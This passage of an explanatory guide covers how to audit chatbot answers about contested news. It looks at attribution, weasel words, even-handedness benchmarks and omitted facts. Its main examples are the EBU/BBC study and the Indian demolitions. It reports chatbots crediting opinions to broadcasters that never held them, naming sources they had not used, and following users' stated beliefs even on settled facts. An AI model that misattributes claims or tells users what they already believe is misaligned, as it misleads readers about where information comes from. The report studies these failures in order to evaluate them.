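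Misattributed opinions were less common than misattributed sources. The journalists found that 6% of all answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact or crediting opinions to the right person, and the rate was about the same for all four chatbots. The EBU published no separate rate for phrases such as "critics say". An answer could credit every opinion to "critics" and "supporters" and still pass this criterion, because readers would at least know they were reading opinions.

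### The answer that made SVT a critic of Orbán

"Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" was one of the hardest questions in the study. Even excluding sourcing problems, 40% of the answers to it had a significant issue. The EBU lists it among the topics that require chatbots to distinguish facts from opinions and attribute claims properly. Sweden's public broadcaster, SVT, asked Gemini the question in Swedish on May 30, 2025, when Orbán was prime minister of Hungary.

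Gemini first called the question complex, with no simple yes or no answer. It then listed points "based on SVT's reporting", including a "slave law" that allowed employers to demand up to 400 hours of overtime a year. It said that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" argued that Orbán's reforms had undermined democratic institutions. Finally, it included SVT among the commentators who point out that he "is gradually dismantling liberal democracy".

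SVT had reported on people who criticised Orbán without taking this position itself, but Gemini presented it as one of the critics. SVT called the result "deeply troubling", since Swedish viewers expect their public broadcaster to be impartial. The phrase "slave law" has a similar problem. The law's opponents used that name, but the answer doesn't attribute it to them, and the introduction to the list makes it look like SVT's.

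The links make the attribution more misleading. The closing statement about "many commentators, including SVT" links to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington whose name does not appear in the published excerpt of the answer. A reader who clicked to find out who the commentators were would find an American advocacy group instead of a Swedish broadcaster.

Gemini's other link does lead to SVT, to a report on thousands of people protesting against the overtime law. The link contains a few words of the article so that a browser can highlight the passage. Those words include references to left-wing opposition members, students and trade unions, and end with "are critical of Orbán's rule" in Swedish, so the page Gemini cited identified some of the critics. Gemini could have written "Opposition parties, students and trade unions protested against the law, SVT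 reported", which would have been accurate and about as short, and would have made SVT the reporter again.

### Whether the prompt caused the false credits

The broadcasters' instruction to use their own sources may explain much of Gemini's result. The EBU suggests that Gemini was responding to the instruction by mentioning the broadcaster without finding its pages. One answer supports this. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini didn't cite NOS, but wrote that it was a reliable news source and that such a basic fact didn't need a link to it.

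For *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), researchers at McGill University asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 news articles from February 2026, with web search turned on. By default, Gemini named a Canadian news source in the text of 2% of its answers, while ChatGPT did so in 54%. When the researchers asked for sources directly, the rate rose to between 74% (Grok) and 97% (Claude). If Gemini rarely names an outlet unasked, it probably wouldn't have produced so many phrases like "according to RTVE" without the broadcasters' instruction.

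The instruction can't be the whole cause, because all four chatbots received it and only Gemini responded this way in more than 4% of answers. Blocked pages are also unlikely to be the cause, since the broadcasters had opened their sites. Most plausibly, the instruction exposed a weakness particular to Gemini at the time. Asking each question with and without the instruction would have tested this, but the study didn't do so. The 54% is best read as the rate for people who ask Gemini for a particular outlet, and the rate for everyone else could be much lower.

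The rate is also for an old model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has replaced several times since the broadcasters tested it. The EBU and the BBC do not appear to have run a later round. When the EBU called for enforceable rules on AI-generated news at an event in Geneva in July 2026, the evidence still included the 45% and 31% from 2025, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

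The choice of chatbot still affects which outlets an answer cites. In the February 2026 audit that used BBC reporting, six chatbots relied on substantially different sets of sources to answer questions about the same events (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*).

An answer that links to its sources may not name them. In the Canadian study, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Bridgman and Owen call this gap "a design choice", because the models could name sources when asked. Readers who don't open the links will often not learn whose reporting they are reading, and are even less likely to learn whom the reporters quoted.

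Readers can use the same finding by asking the chatbot "Who are these critics?" They should then check the names it gives. The Canadian researchers measured whether an answer mentioned a Canadian outlet, but the outlet mentioned may not be the right one. Gemini's answers to the broadcasters also show that a chatbot may supply a requested name without a page to support it.

### The toolkit of failure types

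The EBU and the BBC sorted the faults they found into 38 types in seven groups, and published them as a toolkit with a definition and real examples for each. The toolkit is meant for AI companies, newsrooms and researchers, but ordinary readers can also use it as a checklist.

Four of the types cover most attribution faults:

- Misleading speaker attribution applies to direct quotations, as when ChatGPT credited Zelensky with a remark by his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko.
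- Misleading attribution of opinion covers the SVT case. It also covers "vague, generic or complete lack of attribution" where this makes the answer worse.
- An unverifiable sourcing claim names an organisation as the source but gives no link to it. Gemini did this to the German broadcaster DW by repeatedly mentioning "DW and other sources" without using a single DW page.
- Incorrect attribution of secondary content covers agency reports credited to the outlet that reprinted them.

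One sentence may belong to several types. The sentence about "critics, including SVT" attributes an opinion to the wrong organisation and leaves the real critics unnamed. It helps to record both faults because they need different fixes. Removing SVT's name would fix the first but leave "critics argue", which is still vague.

The toolkit's main weakness for this purpose is that it counts vagueness as a fault only when it affects "the quality of the answer", with no test for when that happens. None of its examples for this type is a plain "critics say". Wikipedia's editors have dealt with that phrase for many years and have more detailed rules.

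### Weasel words

In Wikipedia's style guide, "weasel words" are phrases that seem specific but make only a vague claim. Examples include "some people say", "experts declare", "it is widely thought" and "research has shown". According to the guide, such phrases make a statement look supported without letting readers assess where the view comes from. Editors can add a tag, such as "who?" or "by whom?", which stays visible in the article until somebody supplies a name or removes the claim.

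Vague phrases can pass through this process into chatbot answers. In its answer to Radio France about Musk's alleged salute, Gemini credited one claim to a Wikipedia page "which also references sources". The EBU checked the page and found that it credited the claim to "some media outlets", citing a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. A reader without a subscription could not have found out who had made the claim.

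Wikipedia's tags also gave linguists examples that people had already labelled. In *Finding Hedges by Chasing Weasels* (2009), Viola Ganter and Michael Strube used them to train software to find vague sentences. They described three common forms: subjects that don't specify how many people ("some people"), passive verbs with no one named ("it is believed") and adverbs such as "often" or "probably". The software looked for grammatical patterns and for words that tended to appear near the tags. Editors tag only what they notice, so an untagged sentence may be just as vague as a tagged one.

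A year later, many teams tested their software on the same labelled sentences in a research competition called the CoNLL-2010 shared task. One part was to find uncertain sentences in biology papers, and another was to find them in Wikipedia. Each score combined the share of uncertain sentences a program found with the share of its choices that were right. The best program scored about 86 out of 100 on the biology papers but about 60 on Wikipedia, where it missed nearly half of the uncertain sentences. Biologists mostly signal doubt with a few words such as "may" and "suggest", whereas almost any noun can introduce a vague attribution, from "observers" to "residents" to "the industry".

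Current language models would probably do much better. But the competition also grouped uncertainty with vague attribution, and the two are worth separating. "The fire may have started in the kitchen" expresses uncertainty about a fact, and is often the most honest way to put it. "Some say the fire started in the kitchen" hides who makes the claim. A program that penalised both would push chatbots towards false confidence.

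Searching for set phrases also misses vague attributions that contain a name. In the sample answer, it would catch "supporters say" and "critics argue", and perhaps "its legality is debated", where the passive verb leaves out who is debating. It could easily miss "the BBC and other outlets", because the phrase includes a real organisation. Such software can find sentences for a person to check, but the person still has to decide whether the vagueness is harmful.

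### When a general attribution is fair

Wikipedia's neutrality policy accepts a phrase such as "most people think" if a reliable source supports it, for example a survey of that group. Suppose a pollster asked 2,000 adults in Uttar Pradesh about the demolitions and 55% approved. A chatbot could then fairly write that a majority of adults in the state approve, as long as it named the pollster and gave the date. It could not extend the result to Indians in general. It also couldn't write that people approve because demolitions deter crime, unless the pollster had asked for their reasons.

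A general phrase is also fair when a qualified body has assessed what a profession thinks, or when the names follow in the next sentence. Wikipedia's style guide allows naming the sources afterwards when the phrase opens an article or paragraph. "Human rights groups have condemned the demolitions" is a good opening if the next sentences name the groups and describe what they found. A four-sentence answer rarely has room for both the summary and the details, and when it doesn't, it should usually keep the details.

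Some people have good reasons to stay unnamed. If officials demolish a family's house, the family may fear the consequences of complaining publicly, so a reporter may describe them without naming them and explain why. The chatbot should keep that description instead of just calling the family "critics", and it should not try to identify them. In one error described in the EBU toolkit, ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian court case, although Norwegian outlets had generally withheld the name because of the victim's age.

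Naming one member of a group can also misrepresent the group. If a chatbot uses the angriest critic it can find to represent "critics", readers can verify the quotation and still get the wrong idea of what most critics think. The best example is a person or organisation with standing in the dispute, such as a party to the court case, the minister responsible or a body that has investigated. If the group is divided, the answer may need to give two names or say plainly that its members disagree.

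### Grading the sample answer

None of the four sentences in the sample answer gets higher than the third grade.

The first, "According to the BBC and other outlets, Indian authorities have demolished properties in several states", gives only the BBC's name and leaves the other outlets unnamed. This is the answer's least serious attribution fault, because nobody disputes that the demolitions took place. The chatbot could have dropped the attribution and kept only the link, provided that the linked page confirms the demolitions.

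"Supporters say the demolitions deter crime and enforce planning law" gets the lowest grade. Readers might find out who the supporters are by opening the two links, but the sentence itself names no one whose view they could check. It also joins two claims that sound very different once their speakers are named. In 2022, Uttar Pradesh's government told the Supreme Court that local authorities had acted under planning law and that the demolitions had nothing to do with rioting. The state's chief minister, Yogi Adityanath, had campaigned for re-election that year with the bulldozer as a symbol of his toughness on criminals. Ordinary planning enforcement is not supposed to punish anyone, so demolitions meant to frighten criminals don't qualify. Attributing both claims to unnamed "supporters" hides this conflict.

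"Critics argue that they target Muslims" is worse, since it has neither a name nor a link. Named critics are easy to find. Amnesty International called in February 2024 for an end to the targeted demolition of Muslims' properties, and Jamiat Ulama-i-Hind, an organisation of Islamic scholars, took the issue to the Supreme Court. The two have different kinds of standing, because Amnesty investigated demolitions in several states and Jamiat was a party to the case.

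In the last sentence, "Its legality is debated" leaves out who is debating. A chatbot that tried to identify them would soon come across the Supreme Court's ruling.

With names, the two middle sentences could read: "Uttar Pradesh's government told the Supreme Court it was enforcing planning law. Amnesty International says officials targeted Muslims." This version has eighteen words instead of sixteen, and readers can look up both claims. It leaves out the claim about deterrence, which would need its own named speaker.

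## Checking whether each side is given a real argument

An answer can name each side in a dispute without giving its reasons. "Uttar Pradesh's government defends the demolitions, and Amnesty International opposes them" is accurate and easy to verify, but readers can't judge the dispute without knowing why each side holds its position. This check applies only to the parts of a question that are still open, because building up a case that the evidence or the courts have already rejected creates false balance.

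### What counts as an argument

A position needs a reason, evidence for that reason, and an answer to the other side's best point. Someone who says a town should close its swimming pool might give the cost as the reason, cite the town's accounts as evidence, and answer the swimmers by saying there is another pool two miles away. If the accounts are left out, readers have to take the speaker's word about the cost. They also can't tell whether the speaker has thought about the swimmers unless the other pool is mentioned.

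The second and third sentences of the sample answer contain three positions: that the demolitions deter crime, that they enforce planning law, and that they target Muslims. The answer gives no evidence for any of them and doesn't include any side's response to another. If a short answer has room for only one addition, that addition should usually be evidence, because good evidence often makes the reason for a position obvious.

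Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a useful standard for how well an answer states a case. The company wants Claude to describe each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support", and so pass the "Ideological Turing Test", a phrase the economist Bryan Caplan coined in 2011. A supporter of the demolitions who read the sample would probably agree with its second sentence but feel that it left out everything persuasive. The standard doesn't check whether a case is true, though, because people often recognise and support bad arguments for their own side.

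### The case for the demolitions

The deterrence argument is strongest for gang leaders. Indian courts can take years to reach a verdict, and a gang leader who lives in a large illegal building in the meantime shows the neighbours that he can break the law and go unpunished. Demolition is quick, and everyone nearby sees it. To support the deterrence argument, a chatbot would need crime figures from before and after the demolitions, compared with figures from similar states that demolished nothing. A fall in crime in Uttar Pradesh alone would show little, because its government changed policing in the same years. If the chatbot's search finds no such comparison, it should tell the reader.

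Supporters also have to address the harm to relatives who live in the house and have committed no crime. They can reply that prison harms prisoners' families too, although a prison sentence follows a trial. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling, even a proven deterrent effect would only be an argument for changing the law.

The separate planning argument is that officials can't act against every unlawful building at once, and that an accusation of crime gives an owner no right to keep one. The evidence for this argument is a dated notice and the rule that the building broke. Uttar Pradesh's government told the Supreme Court that it had started proceedings before the riots, which is a real answer to the charge that the demolitions were revenge for them. That doesn't explain why officials chose those buildings or why they demolished them when they did.

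### The case against them

The claim that officials target Muslims when they demolish homes is strongest when it compares neighbouring homes that broke the same building rule, where officials demolished a Muslim family's home and spared a Hindu family's. Amnesty reported in 2024 that officials had left nearby Hindu-owned properties alone, particularly in Gujarat and Madhya Pradesh. A careful answer would add whether those properties were also unlawful, because the comparison requires both homes to have broken the rule.

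If a count showed that most of the demolished homes belonged to Muslims, officials could reply that they had acted against people accused of rioting, and that most of the accused were Muslim. Critics would then need to show that the police had accused people unfairly, which is a different claim.

Officials' own words can be evidence, but only for the claims they bear on. After violence in the town of Khargone in April 2022, Madhya Pradesh's home minister said that houses from which people had thrown stones would become heaps of stones. This is strong evidence that he saw demolition as a punishment, but weaker evidence that officials chose homes because of the owners' religion.

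With some of this evidence added, the two sentences could read: "Uttar Pradesh's government says it began proceedings before the riots. Amnesty says officials in Gujarat and Madhya Pradesh left nearby Hindu-owned properties standing." Each side now has evidence, but the evidence is about different states, so neither side answers the other.

A better example is a single house that officials in Prayagraj demolished in June 2022. It was the home of Javed Mohammad, an activist whom police accused of planning a protest that turned violent. The officials said they had served notice a month before the demolition. His family said they saw no notice until the night before, and that the house belonged to his wife. Readers can see from these accounts what the two sides disagree about and which documents might settle it.

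### Measuring how much emphasis each argument gets

Even when both sides have good arguments, an answer can favour one side by putting its case first, giving it more space, or raising the other side's points only to reject them. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) calls this distribution of emphasis "argument salience" and proposes a way to measure it.

The study uses a public list of 243 short arguments on 28 debate topics, written by a professional debater. Each topic is turned into a neutral question, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?", and put to eight models. Each model answers five times under each of six length conditions: limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words, and no limit. This produced 6,645 answers, excluding refusals. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then classifies whether each answer asserts a listed argument, raises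 it only to reject it, or leaves it out. It agreed with each of two human annotators slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

There are three main measures:

- Coverage is the share of the listed arguments that an answer asserts.
- Priority is how well an argument survives as the word limit shrinks. A "core" argument appears in at least three of the five answers at every limit from 200 words down to 50.
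- Elaboration is the share of an answer's words that develop an argument. A word that serves two arguments counts half towards each, and connecting words, hedges and phrases such as "critics say" don't count.

Two further cues are position and assertion asymmetry. Position is which side's argument comes first in the answer. Assertion asymmetry is how much the balance of words between the sides changes when the count excludes arguments that the answer raises only to reject.

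The elaboration rule is easy to apply by hand to the 40-word sample. The supporters' two arguments take up six words, counting "deter crime", "enforce planning law" and the shared word "demolitions". The critics' argument takes up two, "target Muslims". Supporters therefore have 15% of the answer and critics 5%, a larger imbalance than the ten words to six in the full sentences. The supporters also come first. Assertion asymmetry is zero because the sample doesn't reject any argument.

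Short answers have to leave out most arguments. In answers of up to 100 words, the models included an average of 25% to 33% of the listed arguments, or two or three on a typical topic, so the sample's three positions are about normal for its length. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model averaged more than 58.4%.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan place the arguments on a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian and an economic scale from left to right. All eight models leaned libertarian and left on coverage, priority and elaboration, although Grok 4's economic lean on coverage was no larger than the slightly uneven list of arguments would produce by itself. On average, the models opened with the libertarian side in 62.5% of answers to social questions and with the left in 57.3% of answers to economic ones. When they opened with an authoritarian argument, they rejected it 9.6% of the time,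 compared with 2.0% for libertarian ones. The economic results are less certain because only nine topics fit that scale.

Emphasizing one side isn't necessarily a fault, since some arguments are better than others and the measure doesn't account for their quality. It also counts positions stated without supporting reasons. The list for capital punishment includes both "The death penalty prevents crimes" and the claim that it doesn't deter them, so an answer could raise its coverage by asserting both. In 2012, a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies couldn't show whether the death penalty affects murder rates. A reader would learn more from that finding than from the two opposing claims, and the same applies to the sample's treatment of deterrence.

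### Making the same request about both sides

One answer can't show how a model would have treated the other side. Mirrored prompts make the same request about two opposed subjects so that the replies can be compared. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from the research organisation Center for AI Safety, used 50 pairs of subjects from American and Western politics, such as socialism and capitalism. The researchers asked models to argue separately that each subject was good, bad, right and wrong. They worded each request five ways, which gave 1,000 pairs of replies per model.

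They also listed 38 techniques that can tilt an answer while it still sounds objective. These include vague sourcing, such as "critics say", and false balance. Others are easy to miss, such as writing that one side "noted" something and the other "claimed" it, or putting a point just before a "but" that undercuts it.

GPT-5.5 scored the replies in two ways. For Sentiment Consistency, it compared the two replies in each pair, using the list as a guide, and marked them as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. A score of 100% would mean it found no difference in treatment in any pair. For Helpfulness Consistency, it marked each reply separately on whether the reply did what the user asked. A reply without specific evidence, such as a statistic, a court case or a named person, could get at most half marks, and phrases like "studies show" didn't count as evidence.

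These are some of the results from Phan and colleagues:

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's even-handedness instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus, an older model | 48.6% | 24.4% |

Both scores are needed because a model can do well on the first without arguing for either side. Suppose it answers every request with "This is a complex issue. Supporters see benefits, and critics see harms." Its replies about socialism and capitalism would be identical, so it would score 100% for Sentiment Consistency, but it would score 0% for Helpfulness Consistency because it never makes the case the user asked for.

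The last two rows show a milder version of this. Claude 3 Opus treated the two sides more alike than any newer model without extra instructions, but it was by far the least helpful. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 include ending one-sided content with opposing views or disputes about the facts. When Phan and colleagues added these instructions, Sentiment Consistency rose by 11.5 points and Helpfulness Consistency fell by 11.9.

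Not everyone would call that fall a loss, since a reader may be better off with the opposing view. The test also uses only one-sided requests, while the sample answer was to an open question. Giving both sides was right in that case, and the sample should lose marks only for giving them without evidence.

Helpfulness Consistency averages scores for single replies, so it doesn't measure consistency, despite its name. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both. Small gaps between models also mean little, because the ranking depends on the judge. On the average of the two scores, GPT-5.5 ranked first of six leading models when it was the judge, but fourth when Gemini 3.1 Pro was.

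### What Anthropic and OpenAI test

In November 2025, Anthropic published its own mirrored test, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The main measure, even-handedness, is whether both replies are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The other two measures are how often a model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

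Phan and colleagues later ran newer models on Anthropic's prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 90%, and Grok 4.3 scored only 53%. GPT-5.5 scored just 38.0% on Sentiment Consistency, another test of equal treatment. The scores probably differ mainly because Anthropic's test checks for roughly equal effort, while Sentiment Consistency penalises small differences in framing and word choice. Readers therefore need to know which test was used to interpret a score for "even-handedness".

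A grader can also mistake an empty answer for a fair one. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as an alternative grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude, grading the same pairs, failed them. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of how neutrality changes with the language of the prompt, reports a similar problem. Its OpenAI judge rated two replies equally compliant because both contained plenty of text, even when one had avoided the request. The researchers checked 12 such cases by hand and agreed with a stricter Gemini judge in 11. For the same reason, a lenient grader could easily pass the sample's closing sentence about controversy and debate.

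OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test that scores replies one at a time. It uses about 500 prompts, with five on each of 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grading model checks each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (very biased), the worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

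The sample answer would probably do well on this test because it doesn't refuse, offer an opinion or dismiss anybody, and it mentions both sides. The test checks for five faults, and a lack of evidence isn't one of them. OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation, so it doesn't cover how a model chooses and uses sources. The company estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in the ones that do.

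Later tests fill some of these gaps. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI answers about the news, sorts prompts into types and applies a different standard of neutrality to each. The types include factual questions, requests for one side's case and questions about what should happen. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a similar scheme that fails answers for treating well-supported and poorly supported claims as equal. Both cover only the American left and right.

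*Polistemics* (2026) compares how models treat German and Dutch political parties. In its baseline condition, scores for the German parties ranged only from 94% to 99%, but the gaps grew when the information was incomplete or unclear. In one condition with missing information, the model Qwen scored 28 points lower on Die Linke, a left-wing party, than on the other parties. A chatbot that treats two sides equally in a test may therefore treat them unequally in use if its search finds only one side's case.

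### When the facts favour one side

Mirrored tests assume that the two subjects deserve the same treatment, which isn't always true. The Center for AI Safety's test pairs MSNBC with Fox News, and in one wording the chatbot is asked for evidence that the subject is bad. A good reply about Fox News would mention the $787.5 million it paid in 2023 to settle a defamation suit over false claims about voting machines. MSNBC has no settlement of that size. Another pair is Jane Fonda and Clint Eastwood, and only Fonda posed on a North Vietnamese anti-aircraft gun during the Vietnam War, so accurate replies about them would differ too.

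The instructions to the judge give the best Sentiment Consistency score for "symmetric treatment" and make no exception for such differences. A capable judge may allow for them anyway, but the score doesn't show whether it did. Phan and colleagues write that their approach targets only the contested gap between left and right and leaves consensus positions alone. That aim is reasonable, but comparing two famous people or news channels involves both contested judgments and plain facts.

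The danger is clearest for questions with a known answer. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) told six models that the user believed a statement, such as that DNA carries genetic information, or its opposite. They then asked the models for evidence to support or challenge the belief, followed by a yes-or-no answer. A model that obeyed every request would treat both sides equally but be wrong half the time. The models tended to follow the prompt, even on factual topics.

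Differences in treatment can still be a sign of bias, so a reviewer needs to find out what explains them. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) describes a way to do this by varying the prompt. In one case, the model explains why colleagues keep interrupting an employee in meetings, first for a Black employee and then for a white one. A second version of the prompt replaces race with a description of each person's standing in the workplace, for example that colleagues are quicker to question one of them. A third version states evidence for or against such a difference. If the gap between the explanations shrinks, the facts of the situation may account for it better than the racial label does.

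In Han's test of GPT-5.1, 12 of 32 apparent asymmetries became less clear under this treatment, and the other 20 held up. The test was a small prototype about social groups, and its results changed considerably with the scoring method. Still, it suggests that simply comparing two replies often reveals a real asymmetry but can sometimes mislead.

Wording can also create a difference. The Center for AI Safety pairs "gun control" with "Second Amendment rights", which changes the vocabulary as well as the side. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same and swapped only contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The swap reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed models. Testers should therefore try several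 wordings before attributing a difference to the subject.

Another approach is to ask people on both sides to rate the same answer. To define a neutral answer, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, first keep the answers for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They then choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues. The answers that most often met the definition gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and people liked them only slightly less than answers that took their own side.

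Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to support a carbon tax, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. A symmetrical standard suits questions of value. If they had asked about a settled fact, the answer that both sides approved of most equally might well have been vague.

Stating the strongest case for a claim that turns out to be false raises a related problem. *When Roles Fail* (2026) describes a system in which one model's role is to read political statements charitably. A strict rule to put fact-checks first left that model with nothing to do once a fact-check had refuted the statement, so the researchers tried telling it to look for a "valid core" or a legitimate concern. This gives the model something to do, but it also encourages the kind of "legitimate concerns" that chatbots added after rejecting conspiracy theories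 about the Utøya attack. It is safer to say that the claim is false and make the best case only on a part of the question that is still open.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to argue that the demolitions are justified, and then that they are unjust. The chatbot should put the same effort into both replies, but they need not be equally strong. The second will probably be stronger on the law, without any bias, because it can cite the Supreme Court's ruling and the first has to deal with it. The chatbot would be biased if it dismissed the deterrence argument for lack of crime figures but accepted a claim about officials' motives with no evidence.

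## Checking which legal and human facts are left out

An answer can name the people on each side of a dispute, give each side a good argument, and still leave out the one fact that would change a reader's mind. Readers can catch such an omission by deciding what the answer should contain before they read it.

### Listing the facts first

Someone who knows the subject, or who has spent an hour with the main documents, should be able to list the necessary facts under four headings:

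- the laws and court rulings in force, with their dates
- who acted, and on what authority
- who suffered harm, and how many people
- what remains in dispute, and who will settle it

The list has to come before reading the answer because the answer affects what readers look for. Someone who has read the sample's sentence about deterring crime will probably look for crime figures and may never wonder who else lived in the houses.

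Court judgments are good sources for the list because they usually record what both sides said. A second person, preferably with different sympathies, should then question any item that seems to be there only to help one side. Each item also needs a date, because a list about the demolitions in India that was complete in 2023 would now lack the most important ruling on them.

The reviewer then reads the answer and gives each listed fact one point if the answer states it, half a point if the answer only hints at it, and nothing if it is missing. If the answer says something that points readers away from the fact, the reviewer should also mark that item as misleading, since believing something false is usually worse than not knowing the fact.

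### When a missing fact matters

A long list would make every short answer look bad, so the reviewer has to separate material facts from helpful ones. A fact is material if it would change what a reasonable reader concludes. The US Supreme Court applied a similar test to company law in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), holding that an omitted fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. The court rejected a looser test partly because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information. A chatbot penalised for every omission would do the same to its users.

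Whether an omitted fact matters depends on the question and on what the answer already says. If someone asks only whether officials demolished houses in the town of Khargone in April 2022, "Yes, the day after riots there" is a complete answer. But if the chatbot adds that the legality of such demolitions is debated, it has raised a legal question, so leaving out the Supreme Court's ruling now matters.

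A short answer should never be marked down for leaving out a fact that is helpful but not essential. If an essential fact is missing, the reviewer should check whether it could have replaced something less important in the answer. If so, the answer included the wrong material. Otherwise, it needed another sentence, and the fault may lie with a length limit that the user or developer set.

### Context ratings in the broadcasters' study

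In the 2025 study by European public broadcasters, the EBU and the BBC defined context as the facts and opinions needed for an answer to be fair and for a non-expert to understand it fully. This standard is stricter than materiality, since few short answers let anyone understand a subject fully. Copilot had the highest rate of significant context problems, at 23%, compared with 14% overall and about 10% for each of the other three chatbots. Like the study's other ratings, the rate varied between broadcasters, from 4% to 24%.

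Sweden's SVT suggested that Copilot did worst because it wrote the shortest answers. That is probably part of the explanation, but some of Copilot's omissions had little to do with length, including three that a single sentence each would have fixed. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot didn't explain the calculation, but it did mention that Brexit had helped the United Kingdom avoid tariffs on the EU. When Italy's Rai asked about the recovery of a sunken yacht, the Bayesian, Copilot left out the death of a diver almost a month earlier, which had delayed the work. In another answer, it cited an article about a radio debate but gave only one of the two opposing views.

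ChatGPT's statement that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024 shows how to test the effect of a missing number. The statement suggests a share of 11%, but researchers could investigate only 29 of the events, and 25 is 86% of those. ChatGPT's wording groups the 190 events that nobody investigated with the four in which the researchers didn't find that effect. The true share for the year could be anywhere from 11%, if climate change intensified none of those 190 events, to 98% (215 of 219), if it intensified all of them. ChatGPT therefore gave readers the lowest figure the evidence allows without telling them it was the lowest.

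The 86% figure covers only the 29 events with enough data to investigate, and those may differ from the rest of the year's events. The number 29 is still important, and adding "of the 29 that researchers could investigate" would have fixed the sentence.

Gemini wrote that the US Geological Survey had initially estimated that deaths in the Myanmar earthquake "could exceed 10,000", but it left out the probability. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that the agency's model gave a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Without that figure, readers can't tell how likely the agency considered such a death toll.

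### A study of sensitive topics in 15 countries

The broadcasters asked mostly about current news. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Media and Journalism Research Center, looks at longer-running disputes, including the demolitions in India. It evaluates eight chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok) on two topics for each of 15 countries. The topics for India were the caste system and "bulldozer justice", a common name for the demolitions.

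For each pair, an expert on the country or topic wrote or checked a one-paragraph description. Different experts then put short, neutral questions to the free version of each chatbot, in English and in local languages, and rated the replies using the description. This is close to listing the facts first, although a paragraph is less exact than a list. Using different experts also meant that nobody rated replies against their own text.

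The raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 on four measures. Neutrality meant avoiding partisan or campaigning language, and tone meant using a style suitable for professional use. Factuality meant stating key facts accurately and precisely. Balance meant including the relevant sides and people and treating them fairly.

| Measure | Lowest country averages | Highest country averages |
|---|---|---|
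| Neutrality | Argentina and Indonesia, 3.75 | United Kingdom, 4.69 |
| Tone | Argentina and Indonesia, 4.00 | United Kingdom, 4.56 |
| Factuality | Mexico, Romania and Colombia, 3.75 to 3.81 | Brazil and Egypt, 4.38 |
| Balance | Peru, 3.38; France and India, 3.50 | Brazil, 4.12; Spain, 3.94 |

Chatbots were therefore better at sounding neutral than at covering the people and positions in a dispute. According to the raters' comments, chatbots asked about secularism in France often described the constitutional principle and mentioned "tensions around visible religious symbols", but frequently left out the 2004 law on religious symbols in schools, the 2010 ban on face coverings and the 2021 "separatism" law. A reader who learns only of tensions may think the dispute is about manners, when the state has banned pupils from wearing headscarves in public schools. The raters also said that several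 chatbots discussing political extremism concentrated on the far right and gave less attention to the far left, Islamist networks and excesses by the state.

On Egypt's elections, most chatbots described tightly controlled voting, a dominant presidency and a powerful military, and often mentioned the 2019 amendments that lengthened presidential terms. Some explained more clearly than others the practices that make the elections uncompetitive, such as disqualifying candidates, controlling the media, harassing opposition organisers and imprisoning challengers. "Tightly controlled" is accurate, but without those details it could also describe elections with strict rules on campaign spending.

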